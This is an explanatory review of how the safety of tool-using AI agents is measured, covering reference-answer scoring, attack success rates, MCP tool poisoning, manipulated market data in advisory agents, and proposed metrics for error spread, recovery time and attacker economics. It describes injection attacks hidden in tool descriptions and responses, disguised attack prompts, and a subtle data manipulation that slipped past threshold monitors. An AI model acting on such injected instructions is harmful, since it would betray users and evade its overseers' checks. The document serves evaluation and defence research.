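# Measuring the safety of AI agents beyond correct answers: error spread, recovery time and attackers' costs

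## How agents are scored against a reference answer

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools and acting on their results. A tool is any program or service the model can call, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. An agent refunding a customer might look up the order, check the customer's identity, call the payment system and send a confirmation, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. The agent's trajectory is the record of every message, tool call and tool result in a run, in order.

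Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting models to tools. A developer can write one MCP server for a calendar, for example, and any agent that follows the standard can read the server's description of its tools and call them. The model has to rely on that description and on whatever the tools send back, either of which can be wrong or come from an attacker.

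To test an agent, an evaluator sets a task, lets the agent run and grades the result. Most grades are based on a reference answer, which is an output, call sequence or end state that the evaluator chose in advance as correct. This method takes little effort, is repeatable and is enough for many purposes, but it can miss safety problems because an agent can match the reference and still do harm along the way.

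### The usual ways of scoring

Exact matching is the simplest method. The evaluator stores the right answer as a string, and a program gives the agent 1 point if its answer is identical and 0 if it is not. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, recommends this for questions with one objectively correct answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. It also warns that string matching is brittle. If the stored answer is "4.2 billion", an agent that answers "4,200 million" gets 0 points even though the revenue is the same. In at least one test of agents, exact matching determined the result before any model ran.

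An evaluator can also compare the agent's tool calls with a list of required calls. For a refund, the guide's example list requires calls that verify identity, process a refund of at most 100, and send a confirmation. The program checks that the trajectory contains each required call with acceptable arguments, so an agent that reaches the same result by another valid method fails.

End-state checks avoid that problem by ignoring the agent's steps and using a program to inspect the environment after the run. For a flight-booking agent, the program checks whether a reservation exists in the database, even if the agent says it has booked the flight. The reference can still be too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

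Where a task has many good answers, evaluators often use a model judge, a second language model that reads the output or the whole trajectory and scores it against written criteria. Judges handle free text well, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites inconsistent verdicts in about 40% of cases when the order of the answers changes, scores inflated by about 15% for wordy answers, and a bias of 5–7% towards a judge's own output. The review covers 40 benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026, of which 28 score by fixed rules, 7 by model judge, 4 by a mixture and 1 by human-written criteria.

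Security tests turn the comparison round. The evaluator writes down what an attacker wants, attacks the agent many times and counts how often the attacker gets it. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, has the plain formula:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of successful attacks}}{\text{total number of attempts}}$$

All of these scores vary from run to run because a model can act differently on the same input. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and often report the chance that an agent passes $k$ times in a row. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, *DUMA-Bench* estimates that chance as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has a 75% success rate, but its estimated chance of passing three times in a row is 20/56, or about 36%.

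### What the reference leaves out

The most obvious thing a reference answer misses is side effects. For example, an agent might book the right hotel but also follow an instruction hidden in a tool's description and send the traveller's passport scan to a stranger. A check for the hotel reservation would still pass. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through poisoned MCP tools, therefore reports two scores for each of eight models: the share of test cases in which the malicious instruction left a real trace in the test environment, such as a new file or outgoing data, and the share in which the user got what they asked for. When both scores are high, the user has no reason to suspect an attack.

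In tests, some agents completed their task correctly even though an attack on them had succeeded, so checking for correct results does not rule out a compromise. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) covers attacks that come through skills, the reusable packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Among runs in which the agent fully completed the original task, the rate of successful attacks was still substantial.

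Scoring against a reference answer also doesn't measure how serious a failure was. In an example from Li and colleagues, one agent sends an unnecessary notification and another transfers $10,000 to the wrong account, and a pass/fail test counts each as one failure. The score doesn't measure how long a failure lasted either. If an agent takes a clinic's booking system offline by mistake and then restores it, the final database is the same whether the outage lasted four minutes or nine hours.

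Scoring can also miss how an error in one step affects later ones. If an agent fetches a wrong exchange rate in its second step and copies it into forty invoices, a check on one invoice finds one error, and a check on whether the agent sent forty invoices finds none. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) simulated an agent that answered a stream of questions by retrieving evidence, sometimes calling a tool, and writing an answer. Partway through, the researchers made retrieval weaker and tool results noisier, and they compared filters that decide which runs to accept. After the change, a filter that judged only the final answer accepted runs with a measured risk of 0.104, compared with 0.003 for a filter that scored retrieval, tool use and the answer together. The researchers designed the simulation to isolate this failure, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate how common it is.

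A good average score is weaker evidence of safety when an attacker can choose which requests to send. Suppose an agent handles 99 of 100 test requests safely. Ordinary users who send those requests at random get an unsafe response 1% of the time, but an attacker who has found the failing request can send it every time. A fixed list of test cases also covers only the entry points its author thought of, and there are many. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists eight stages at which someone can interfere with a system, from the collection of training data to maintenance after release. It also describes how attackers combine positions. For example, a person may start as an ordinary user, poison a public web page, wait for the agent to retrieve it and use the agent's reaction to gain further access.

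A June 2025 position paper proposed measures for three of these gaps: how far one fault spreads, how long a critical task may stay down, and whether an exploit is profitable for the attacker.

### A financial adviser with manipulated data

*Sell Me This Stock*, a 2026 experiment, replayed 23-turn advisory conversations with eight language models, once with clean market data and once with manipulated data. The usual quality scores hardly differed between the two runs, but in 65–99% of the turns with manipulated data, depending on the model, the agent recommended something that did not fit the client's stated risk profile.

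*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version with seven models, describes the set-up in detail. The test used ten clients and ten stocks, each stock with a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). At every turn the agent could look up market data, news and its own notes on the client, and then returned a ranked list of three to five stocks. In the manipulated sessions the researchers replaced each risk score $r$ with $6 - r$, so Tesla's score went from 5 to 1. They also adjusted the volatility figures to match, planted three misleading headlines and added a triple-leveraged fund with a displayed risk of 1.

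The quality score was NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a standard measure for ranked recommendations. Each recommended item has a relevance grade, here from expert rankings. The score adds up the grades, giving less weight to items further down the list, and divides by the total for the best possible list:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{\text{ideal total}} \sum_k \frac{\text{rel}(k)}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

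The weak point is $\text{rel}(k)$, which was the same for every client. Amazon and Verizon had similar grades, so an agent's score barely fell when it replaced Verizon with Amazon on a cautious client's list.

To measure safety, Wu and colleagues gave each client a risk ceiling of 2 for low tolerance, 3 for moderate and 5 for high. They counted a turn as a violation if any stock on the list exceeded the client's ceiling. They also calculated a second version of NDCG that gives zero credit to any stock above the ceiling. Their results for the seven models were as follows.

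| Model | NDCG, clean → manipulated | NDCG with risk ceiling, clean → manipulated | Violating turns, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.692 → 0.700 | 0.384 → 0.305 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.654 → 0.632 | 0.278 → 0.272 | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.651 → 0.707 | 0.383 → 0.218 | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 → 0.727 | 0.443 → 0.333 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 → 0.723 | 0.467 → 0.290 | 93% |
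| Ministral 3 14B | 0.656 → 0.673 | 0.505 → 0.298 | 68% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.691 → 0.722 | 0.508 → 0.335 | 90% |

For four of the seven models the ordinary score went up when the data was false.

However, much of the 65–99% violation rate would have occurred without any manipulation, since the agents broke the client's ceiling in 46–78% of turns even with clean data. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small choice of stocks, to the rule that a single unsuitable stock makes the whole list a violation, and to clients whose stated risk tolerance differed from the one their choices revealed. A more informative measure is how far the riskiest stock exceeded the ceiling. Manipulation raised this by 0.13 to 0.48 risk points per turn, a real effect but much smaller than the headline rates suggest.

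The full manipulation was also so crude that any operator who compared the tool's risk scores with an independent list would have caught it every time. Wu and colleagues tried a subtler version on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that moved scores by at most one step. Their threshold monitors did not detect it, and it still changed the recommendations 61% as much as the full attack.

Two abstracts of *Sell Me This Stock*, the later paper, differ on whether the agents noticed the manipulation. According to one, the agents did not push back against the false data in any turn. According to the other, Claude Sonnet detected the manipulation in about 2% of turns but recommended the same stocks anyway. The second account fits the preprint, which has about five detections in Claude's 230 turns. The researchers then added a check that compared the tool data with the model's own knowledge. On a frontier model, this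 check flagged the manipulation in 99–100% of turns, but overall the recommendations became no more suitable.

### Widening the reference

A defender of reference answers can reply that the stock experiment shows only that the reference was badly chosen. An evaluator can define a set $G$ of permitted end states and a set $F$ of forbidden actions, rather than a single correct answer, and pass a run only if it ends in $G$ and includes no action from $F$. In a refund task, for example, the refund must appear in the ledger, and the agent must not have emailed the customer's records to anyone outside the company.

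This is a strong reply, and the table above supports it. The risk ceiling is a one-line rule that widens the reference in this way. Adding it makes the damage visible by lowering the ratio of manipulated to clean scores, averaged over turns, from around 1 to between 0.51 and 0.74. ST-WebAgentBench, a web-browsing benchmark in the review by Li and colleagues, similarly pairs 375 tasks with policies on matters such as user consent, and counts a task as complete only if the agent also follows the policies. On average, this lowers the completion rate to less than two-thirds of its nominal value. A wider $G$ would also have prevented Opus 4.5's failure on the flight task, if someone had thought of the loophole beforehand.

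Much of an agent's safety can be scored against a reference answer, but only the part that someone was able to list beforehand.

The list is harder to write than it looks, even for stocks. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice from language models, uses a distinction from financial regulation between a client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it, which depends on savings, time horizon and need for cash. The risk ceiling in the experiment above only catches advice that exceeds the client's willingness. A client who says they love risk but needs all their money next year would have a ceiling of 5, so every stock would pass, even though the advice could be ruinous.

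A reference also has to rest on facts that the attacker cannot alter. The researchers could apply their ceiling because they had the true risk scores. When they told the agents to check their own recommendations, the check failed because the agents relied on the same manipulated data. *Sell Me This Stock* ends with a call for a suitability check against a source that the agent cannot influence. Researchers always have such a source in a laboratory, but a company that buys its market data from one supplier may not.

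A run passes or fails depending on whether its result is in the set of accepted answers. An evaluator can add checkable limits, such as "service back within 30 minutes" or "no loss above $500", but someone must first justify those figures and have a way to measure the outage and the loss. Even then, a run that misses the time limit by a minute gets the same mark as one that misses it by a day. The check also happens when the run ends, so it doesn't cover later effects on systems that depend on the result, such as when a wrong figure in a shared database passes to whatever reads the database next.

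### Why attack success rate does not fill the gap

Attack success rate, which counts harmful events directly, also compares an agent's behavior with a reference. The reference describes the attacker's goal instead of the right answer, and the measure has most of the same omissions. Some variant of it is the main measure in 12 of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed.

Attack success rates also measure different things in different benchmarks. *DUMA-Bench* reports the share of attempts in which the agent breaks one of the security conditions for its task. *When the Manual Lies* calculates its rate over test cases, averages it across five runs, and counts an attack as successful only when there is physical evidence in the test environment. The *SkillSafetyBench* rate described earlier excludes every run in which the agent did not finish its job. In *SoK*, a review of security in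 multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 13 of the 44 evaluation works they examined calculate an attack success rate, but with different units and success conditions, so 60% in one may refer to a different event from 60% in another. They want authors to name the unit (per message, per agent, per run) and define the event that counts as a success.

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four benchmarks to see whether the safety rankings agreed. They found no sign of agreement, with a result of 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That figure deserves some caution because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had an attack success rate of 100% on one benchmark and 0% on another, although both test for malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. Li and colleagues take the 100% as genuine vulnerability, but a split that extreme is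 a reason to recheck the scoring first. Their counts of what benchmarks measure do not depend on the scoring.

On those counts, only 2 of the 40 benchmarks weight failures by severity. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that analyse databases, shows how a score can omit severity even when researchers have measured it. For attacks meant to waste computing resources, the study divided the resources used in the attacked run by those used in a normal one, and counted the attack as successful if the ratio was above 5. A request that uses six times the normal amount therefore counts the same as one that uses six hundred times. The study does vary this cutoff and, for attacks that hijack the agent, publishes the full spread of outcomes, so a careful reader can recover some of the information that the success percentage leaves out.

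A single end-to-end rate also doesn't show how far an attack spread, as Yang and colleagues note. An attack that the first agent stopped and one that passed through several agents before being blocked both count as failed, though the second may have left false entries in several memories. None of the benchmarks reviewed by Li and colleagues focuses primarily on how errors cascade through a multi-step plan.

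A low rate can also come from weakness. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure safety but not useful work, so an agent that refuses everything, or is too clumsy to carry out the attacker's instructions, gets a perfect score. WASP, a test of web agents, calls this "security by incompetence", which weakens as models improve.

Finally, the success rate is an average over attacks that the evaluator picked. If nine of ten attacks never work and the tenth always does, the rate is 10%, but an attacker who knows which one works succeeds every time. An attacker who doesn't know can retry, and ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give about a 65% chance of at least one success. The formula also omits the cost of each attempt and the gain from a success. A 2% success rate against an agent that can make bank transfers may be worth far more to a thief than a 60% rate against one that manages a calendar.

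## The June 2025 proposal for three safety measures

The three measures come from *We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems* (2025), a position paper by Fang, Yao and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and the University of Science and Technology of China. Most of the paper is about the broader worry that MCP lets third-party software into agent systems. The measures appear in one long sentence in its list of future research.

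### The third party

Researchers who study jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety rules, usually assume two parties, with the user as the attacker. Fang and colleagues argue that MCP adds a third, the operator of the tool, who may profit from misleading the agent even when the user and the model's developer both want it to behave. A shop could hide text in a product description to make the agent call a payment service. A medical device could send false patient readings that lead to a harmful treatment. An attack on one tool can also affect another. In their food-delivery example, someone alters a weather service to change the routes that a separate planning service picks.

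Such attacks have since occurred outside the laboratory. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on what researchers called the first malicious MCP server in real use, a copy of a legitimate email tool with rogue code added. A tool can also change after a user has approved it. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved their remote endpoint to a different host. Many of these changes are probably harmless, since a reworded description counts. But the registry doesn't record tool definitions, so neither Kraishan nor anyone else relying on it can tell whether the tools themselves have changed.

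Outsiders often can't inspect the code either, because many MCP servers run on the publisher's own infrastructure. *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, in Infosecurity Magazine, puts the share at 67%, using figures from the security vendor Ox Security. The figure appears to cover servers that Ox had already flagged as suspicious, so it may not hold for MCP servers in general.

### The pilot experiments

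Fang and colleagues built a test framework called SafeMCP, which turns existing agent tasks into tasks with MCP tools. Their main experiment used 20 tasks from a simulated web shop and a crafting game. They applied six attack prompts to each task, placing them either in a tool's description or in its response, for a total of 240 trials. They tested eight models from the GPT, Qwen and Doubao families, using a plain attack and five methods of disguising it, such as a cipher or a story within a story.

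Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack method. The plain attack succeeded in 10% of trials on Doubao-1.5-Pro and 67% on Qwen3-14B, and the highest rate for any method was 77%, also on Qwen3-14B. An appendix splits the results by where the attack text appeared. On seven of the eight models, the plain attack succeeded more often when the text was in the tool's response than when it was in the tool's description.

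The Qwen3 figures may be unreliable. For six of the eight models, the plain-attack rate in the main table is the average of the two halves in the appendix. For Qwen3-14B, the halves are 10% and 56%, which average 33%, but the main table gives 67%.

The other scores are hard to interpret:

- "Relative accuracy loss" compares an agent's accuracy before and after an attack. In one passage the authors treat a high value as evidence of damage, and in another they treat a fall in the value as a cost of their defence. A score of 0.85 could therefore mean that the agent lost 85% of its accuracy or kept 85% of it.
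- The "harm rate" reaches 3.44, so it can't be a share of trials. It may count several kinds of harm per output, but the authors give no formula.

The experiment also used a narrower definition of a successful attack than the paper's examples suggest. The sample attack prompts are requests for harmful text, such as a script that exploits software flaws, and the researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool to determine whether an attack had succeeded. They did not test whether an agent would pay the wrong person or pass a false reading to another tool.

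The researchers also tried two kinds of defence. When they asked models whether a service was malicious, the models caught every plain attack but missed some disguised ones. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the tools' responses lowered the attack success rate but sometimes removed information the agent needed. The pilot supports the claim that text from a tool can steer an agent. But it used only 20 tasks and models from 2024 and early 2025, so it provides little evidence of how often that would happen to a current agent in real use.

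### The passage that names the measures

In their section on evaluation, Fang and colleagues write that comparing an answer with a ground truth output cannot quantify safety. They then nominate three measures as worth exploring:

- **Cascading impact scores** would measure how one compromised service spreads errors through the tools that depend on it. Their example is the corrupted ratio of the workflow.
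- **Recovery latency thresholds** would set the maximum tolerable downtime for critical tasks. Their examples are recovery in under a second for medical agents and in hours for academic research tools.
- **Attacker economic viability** would be the cost-to-impact ratio of an exploit, used to separate theoretical vulnerabilities from high-risk threats.

The paper names these measures but doesn't fully define them. It gives no formulas, units or data, which is normal for a position paper but leaves most of the work of developing the measures to anyone who wants to use them. The authors suggest building a judge model to score each one. A judge that reads only the agent's trajectory would lack much of the necessary information, since the trajectory doesn't show when an attacker broke into an outside service or how much the attack cost.

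### An expense agent with a false exchange rate

Suppose an agent makes eight tool calls to reimburse an employee for a hotel stay abroad. An attacker has compromised the exchange-rate service it uses in call 2.

| Call | Action | Depends on the exchange rate? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the receipt | No |
| 2 | Fetch the exchange rate | Source of the fault |
| 3 | Convert the total | Yes |
| 4 | Look up the employee's bank details | No |
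| 5 | Check the converted total against the travel limit | Yes |
| 6 | Write the converted total in the ledger | Yes |
| 7 | Look up the cost centre | No |
| 8 | Pay the converted total | Yes |

Calls 3, 5, 6 and 8 all use the false rate. The corrupted ratio is 5/8 if the source counts as a corrupted step, and 4/7 if the evaluator leaves it out of both the numerator and the denominator. Neither ratio would change if the fault had reached call 7 instead of call 8, even though only call 8 moves money.

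Suppose the attacker compromises the service at 09:00. The company detects the problem at 09:40, stops the agent at 09:45 and restores correct service at 11:00. The recovery latency is 120 minutes if measured from the compromise, 80 from detection and 75 from the stop. With a limit of 90 minutes, the company misses the target by the first measure and meets it by the other two.

The word "downtime" is also a problem, because most of the harm happened while the agent was still running. It paid claims at the wrong rate for 45 minutes before it was stopped at 09:45, and it was down only from then until 11:00. Stopping it increased the downtime but reduced the damage, so a rule that penalised only downtime would encourage the company to leave a compromised agent running.

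For the attacker's side, suppose each attempt costs $200 and succeeds half the time. A success costs the company $5,000 but brings the attacker only $300. On average, each attempt then costs the company $2,500, while the attacker's result is

$$0.5 \times \$300 - \$200 = -\$50.$$

If "impact" means the victim's expected loss, the cost-to-impact ratio is 200/2,500, or 0.08, which makes the exploit look very cheap and dangerous. If it means the attacker's expected gain, the ratio is 200/150, or about 1.33, and the attacker can expect to lose money. Both ratios fit the wording of the proposal.

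### What each definition must settle

Two evaluators could follow the proposal and still report different numbers for the same incident. For comparable results, they would have to agree on the following points.

For the spread of a fault:

- **The unit.** An evaluator can count tool calls, outputs, agents or the links between them. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) proposes counting the hops an attack travels in one scenario and the number of agents that pass on misinformation in another, along with whether the misinformation persists over time. A fault that travels through five agents in a line and one that goes directly from one agent to five others can affect the same number of agents with very different hop counts.
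- **The denominator.** If a developer adds eight harmless logging calls to the expense agent, its corrupted ratio falls from 5/8 to 5/16 and the wrong payment stays the same.
- **What makes a step corrupted.** A step can receive false data without acting on it. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the results that data-analysis tools returned while leaving the source tables intact. Across three agent set-ups with a GPT model, task success fell by 26–39 percentage points. In one of them, false data reached 86% of runs and 67% of runs still succeeded, so the agent must have received false data and still answered correctly in at least 53% of runs. Counting every step that false data reached would overstate the damage there.
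- **The weights.** Someone has to decide how much more a payment matters than a ledger entry, or accept that the measure treats them equally.
- **One run or many.** The corrupted ratio describes a single run. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, instead defines the probability that compromising one agent makes at least a chosen fraction of all the agents fail. Estimating that requires many trials or a model of how errors spread.

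For recovery:

- **When the clock starts.** *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) measures from the tool failure to the moment the agent resumes correct execution, which gives 120 minutes in the expense example if the compromise counts as the failure. Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, starts the clock when the system detects a fault, which gives 80. But Or also breaks the same interval into time to detect, time to decide and time to execute. The time to detect should be zero if the clock starts at detection, so the definition is unsettled even within one paper.
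- **When the clock stops.** Repairing the source may leave its effects in place. *Airlock* (2026) describes a smart-home system in which a bad schedule entry contaminated an assistant's shared memory. Some of the resulting commands would come from work that had not yet run when the alert fired, so cancelling the commands already in the queue could not stop them. In the expense example, a correct exchange rate at 11:00 doesn't reverse the payments or fix the ledger. If the clock stops only when someone has corrected both, recovery could take days.
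- **How to combine incidents.** Or suggests reporting the median as well as the mean, because a few long waits for human approval can distort the mean. For safety, those long waits may matter most. If nine recoveries take one minute and a tenth takes ten hours, the median is one minute and the mean is about an hour, and neither shows that a critical task was once down for ten hours.
- **Where the limit comes from.** A latency is a measurement, and a threshold is a decision about how much interruption a task can bear. The proposal combines the two. Rules on business continuity, which predate AI agents, offer ways to set such limits.

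For the attacker's economics:

- **Whose money counts.** The victim's loss shows how much a defence is worth, while the attacker's gain shows whether a profit-seeking attacker would bother. The second calculation has a break-even point, the take per success at which the attacker covers the cost.
- **What an attempt costs.** The $200 might pay for work that the attacker can reuse. Spread over ten attempts, it comes to $20 each, and the average result changes from a loss of $50 to a gain of $130.
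- **Whether the attacker wants money.** A competitor or a saboteur might gladly pay $50 per attempt to cause $2,500 of damage. A low score for economic viability would be false comfort against either of them.
- **Whether to use a ratio.** An exploit that costs $2 and does $50 of damage has the same cost-to-impact ratio as one that costs $200 and does $5,000, so a ratio alone hides the size of the loss.

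Some of these points have no single right answer. A hospital may want recovery time measured from the fault, while a team running the repair process may want it measured from detection, because that is the part it controls. Reporting the four timestamps would serve both better than reporting one latency.

### Metrics from execution logs

A March 2026 review, *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), goes further towards usable definitions. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review paper. This review is separate from the one by Yang and colleagues.) It defines a set of security metrics and describes how to compute them from structured logs that record each action with its time, arguments, cost and policy decision. It reports no measured values, so the formulas are still proposals.

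The **unsafe-action rate** is the share of test scenarios in which the agent takes an action that violates a policy. If $S$ is the set of scenarios, then

$$\text{UAR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\{\text{violation}(s)\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if scenario $s$ contains a violation and 0 otherwise. A companion metric, the policy adherence rate, is the share of individual actions that comply. The two can look very different. Suppose an agent runs ten scenarios of eight calls each and makes one forbidden call in five of them. Its unsafe-action rate is 50%, but its policy adherence rate is 75/80, or about 94%.

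The unsafe-action rate also depends on the mix of tests, because $S$ includes harmless scenarios as well as attacks. An agent that violates policy in 20 of 100 attack scenarios has a rate of 20%. Adding 100 harmless scenarios that it handles correctly halves the rate to 10%, although the agent is no safer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend a fixed number of trials for each type of attack, which would limit this problem if evaluators reported each type separately.

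Deciding what counts as a violation is harder. The expense agent had permission to make all eight calls, and the payment may have been under the travel limit at the false exchange rate. A permissions check would find no violation, so the run's unsafe-action rate would be 0. To catch the error, the evaluator would need a rule about the correct amount and a trustworthy exchange rate. The metric therefore still relies on a reference, though one that covers actions as well as answers.

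Two other metrics come closer to measuring spread and recovery. **Privilege-escalation distance** is the smallest number of links between an untrusted input and a privileged action, on a graph of which parts of the system can influence which others. If each tool call is a point on the graph, the distance in the expense example is two, from the exchange rate to the conversion and from there to the payment. A short distance means an attacker has few barriers to cross, but the metric doesn't count how many other steps the fault reaches. **Time-to-contain** is the time from the start of an incident until an operator or an automatic switch contains it. If stopping the agent at 09:45 counts as containment, the time is 45 minutes, a fourth figure for the same incident. The authors recommend running drills and reporting the median time along with the slowest cases.

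**Patch half-life** measures how quickly a fix reaches the systems that need it. If $N(t)$ is the number of deployments still vulnerable at time $t$ and $t_0$ is the starting time, the half-life is the smallest $\Delta t$ for which

$$N(t_0 + \Delta t) = \tfrac{1}{2}N(t_0).$$

If 400 companies run a vulnerable tool and 200 have fixed it after three days, the half-life is three days. Unlike a radioactive half-life, this doesn't imply that half of the remaining 200 will install the fix in the next three days, and some may never install it. A small flaw in the formula is that it requires exactly half of the deployments to still be vulnerable, which is impossible with 401 deployments. The condition should be "at most half".

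Getting the data is a bigger obstacle, because one agent's log doesn't show how many other deployments are vulnerable. Someone has to keep an inventory. For some MCP servers, the half-life may have no finite value. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) covers research by the security firm Glow Labs on old servers with four serious vulnerabilities. The maintainers archived the code in May 2025 and said no fix would come from that repository, but developers and their agents keep installing the old packages. Glow Labs has counted more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025. One company can download the same package many times, so this isn't a count of deployments, but it suggests that $N(t)$ could be rising. If it is, an evaluator should report the half-life as undefined rather than leave the server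 out of an average.

The last of these metrics, **cost-exploit susceptibility**, is the expected monetary loss when an attacker follows a given strategy $\pi$ over $T$ steps:

$$\text{CES}_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(a_t)\right].$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the agent takes at step $t$, and $c(a_t)$ is its price. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the different ways a run can go, since the agent and its environment both vary. Dehghantanha and Homayoun price API calls, computing, storage and outgoing data, so the measure suits attacks that run up a victim's bill by trapping an agent in a loop of expensive calls. They also recommend a worst-case figure and a version with rate limits, such as dollars per hour under stress.

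The same formula would leave out nearly all of the loss in the expense example. If each of the eight calls costs one cent, an attacked run costs $0.08, about the same as a normal run. An evaluator could extend $c$ to include wrongful payments, which would bring the expected loss per attempt to about $2,500. But the formula would still leave out the attacker's $200 cost and $300 gain, because it covers only the costs of the agent's actions. An evaluator would need to get those two figures from outside the agent's logs to calculate whether the attack is profitable.

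## A test in which exact matching fixed the result in advance

To measure how far a fault spreads and how an agent recovers, an evaluator has to know which later steps the fault made wrong and when the steps became right again. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used the obvious method, comparing every step in chains of tool calls with a reference. They found that their scoring rule had fixed both results before any model ran. After one mistake, every later step counted as wrong, so a model that was good at correcting itself would get the same score as one that never did.

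### Chains of calls with hidden constants

Each task was a chain of one, two, four, six or eight tool calls, and each call after the first depended on the result of the one before it. A tool took in a whole number and returned another, using the formula

$$\text{output} = (a \times \text{input} + b) \bmod M,$$

where "mod $M$" means the remainder after division by $M$. Every tool had its own constants $a$ and $b$, which the model never saw. At each step the model had to pick the next tool, using a rule based on whether the current number was even or odd, and pass the number to it.

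Suppose the current number is 18 and the rule sends even numbers to a tool with $a = 37$ and $b = 412$. The tool returns 1,078. A model that misapplies the rule and picks a tool with $a = 53$ and $b = 90$ gets 1,044. The wrong call produces no error message, so the model continues from 1,044 while the reference continues from 1,078.

The researchers ran every chain in two ways. In one arm of the experiment they gave the model a clean history, so that at each step it saw only correct earlier calls and results. In the other arm the model worked from its own history, including any mistakes. They defined three quantities:

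- **Local correctness**, $p_t$, is the probability that the model gets step $t$ right after a clean history.
- **Global correctness**, $g_t$, is the probability that it gets step $t$ right in its own run.
- **Propagation loss**, $L_t = 1 - g_t/p_t$, is the share of its clean-history accuracy that the model loses in its own run.

For llama-3.1-8b, a small open-weight model, local correctness was 0.572 and global correctness 0.179 in chains of six calls, so

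$$L_6 = 1 - \frac{0.179}{0.572} \approx 0.69.$$

Only two models made enough mistakes to give a clear picture. Each figure below averages over all the steps in chains of that length.

| Calls in chain | llama-3.1-8b: $p$ | $g$ | $L$ | allam-2-7b: $p$ | $g$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 | 0.383 | 0.350 | 0.087 |
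| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 | 0.427 | 0.208 | 0.514 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 | 0.475 | 0.150 | 0.684 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 | – | – | – |

The loss at one call is zero by design, because there is no earlier step and both arms use the same prompt. Llama's clean-history accuracy falls as the chains get longer, which suggests that a longer history lowers accuracy somewhat even when it contains no mistakes. Dividing $g$ by $p$ removes that effect, since the histories in both arms are equally long. The paper describes the loss as rising steadily with depth, but for llama it levels off between six and eight calls. The figure for eight calls comes from only 23 chains.

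The paper also appears to mislabel some counts. It reports that llama made about 20 mistakes at each step of the six-call chains with a clean history, and that its mistakes rose from 21 to 40 in the model's own runs. But the table implies averages of about 28 and 53 for llama. The counts fit allam-2-7b, which ran 40 chains of that length. Whichever model they belong to, they show the same pattern, in which the two arms start level and then diverge.

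### Why no later call could match

In the example above, the model now has 1,044, which is even. Suppose it picks the right tool for an even number and copies 1,044 correctly. The scorer checks the choice of tool against 1,044 and accepts it. But it compares the argument with the reference value, 1,078, and marks the call wrong.

To pass, the model would have to send 1,078. It can't work out that number without knowing 37 and 412, and the number appears nowhere in its history. The next tool turns 1,044 into another number outside the reference chain, and the same happens at the following step. Noorain and colleagues put the chance of returning to the reference chain by coincidence at about 1 in 100,000 per step.

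The models took 869 steps after an earlier mistake in the same run, and the scorer marked all of them wrong. In 580 cases, the model had a further step in which it could have returned to the reference chain, but it never did. At odds of 1 in 100,000 per case, the expected number of returns is 0.0058, so a result of zero was almost certain however well the models could correct themselves.

This matters because the researchers had planned to estimate two properties of each model. One was a severity parameter, $\pi$, for how much an earlier mistake lowers the accuracy of later calls:

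$$\pi = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct after a mistake})}{P(\text{correct with a clean history})}.$$

The scoring rule makes the numerator zero, so $\pi$ equals 1 for any model that makes a mistake and then continues. The data contain no information about the other property, the recovery rate, which is the chance that a run gets back on track at the next step. A model that corrects itself 20% of the time would score zero, the same as one that never does.

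The propagation loss then follows from the clean-history accuracy alone. A call can only count as correct if every earlier call was correct, so the loss at step $t$ is

$$L_t = 1 - p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{t-1}.$$

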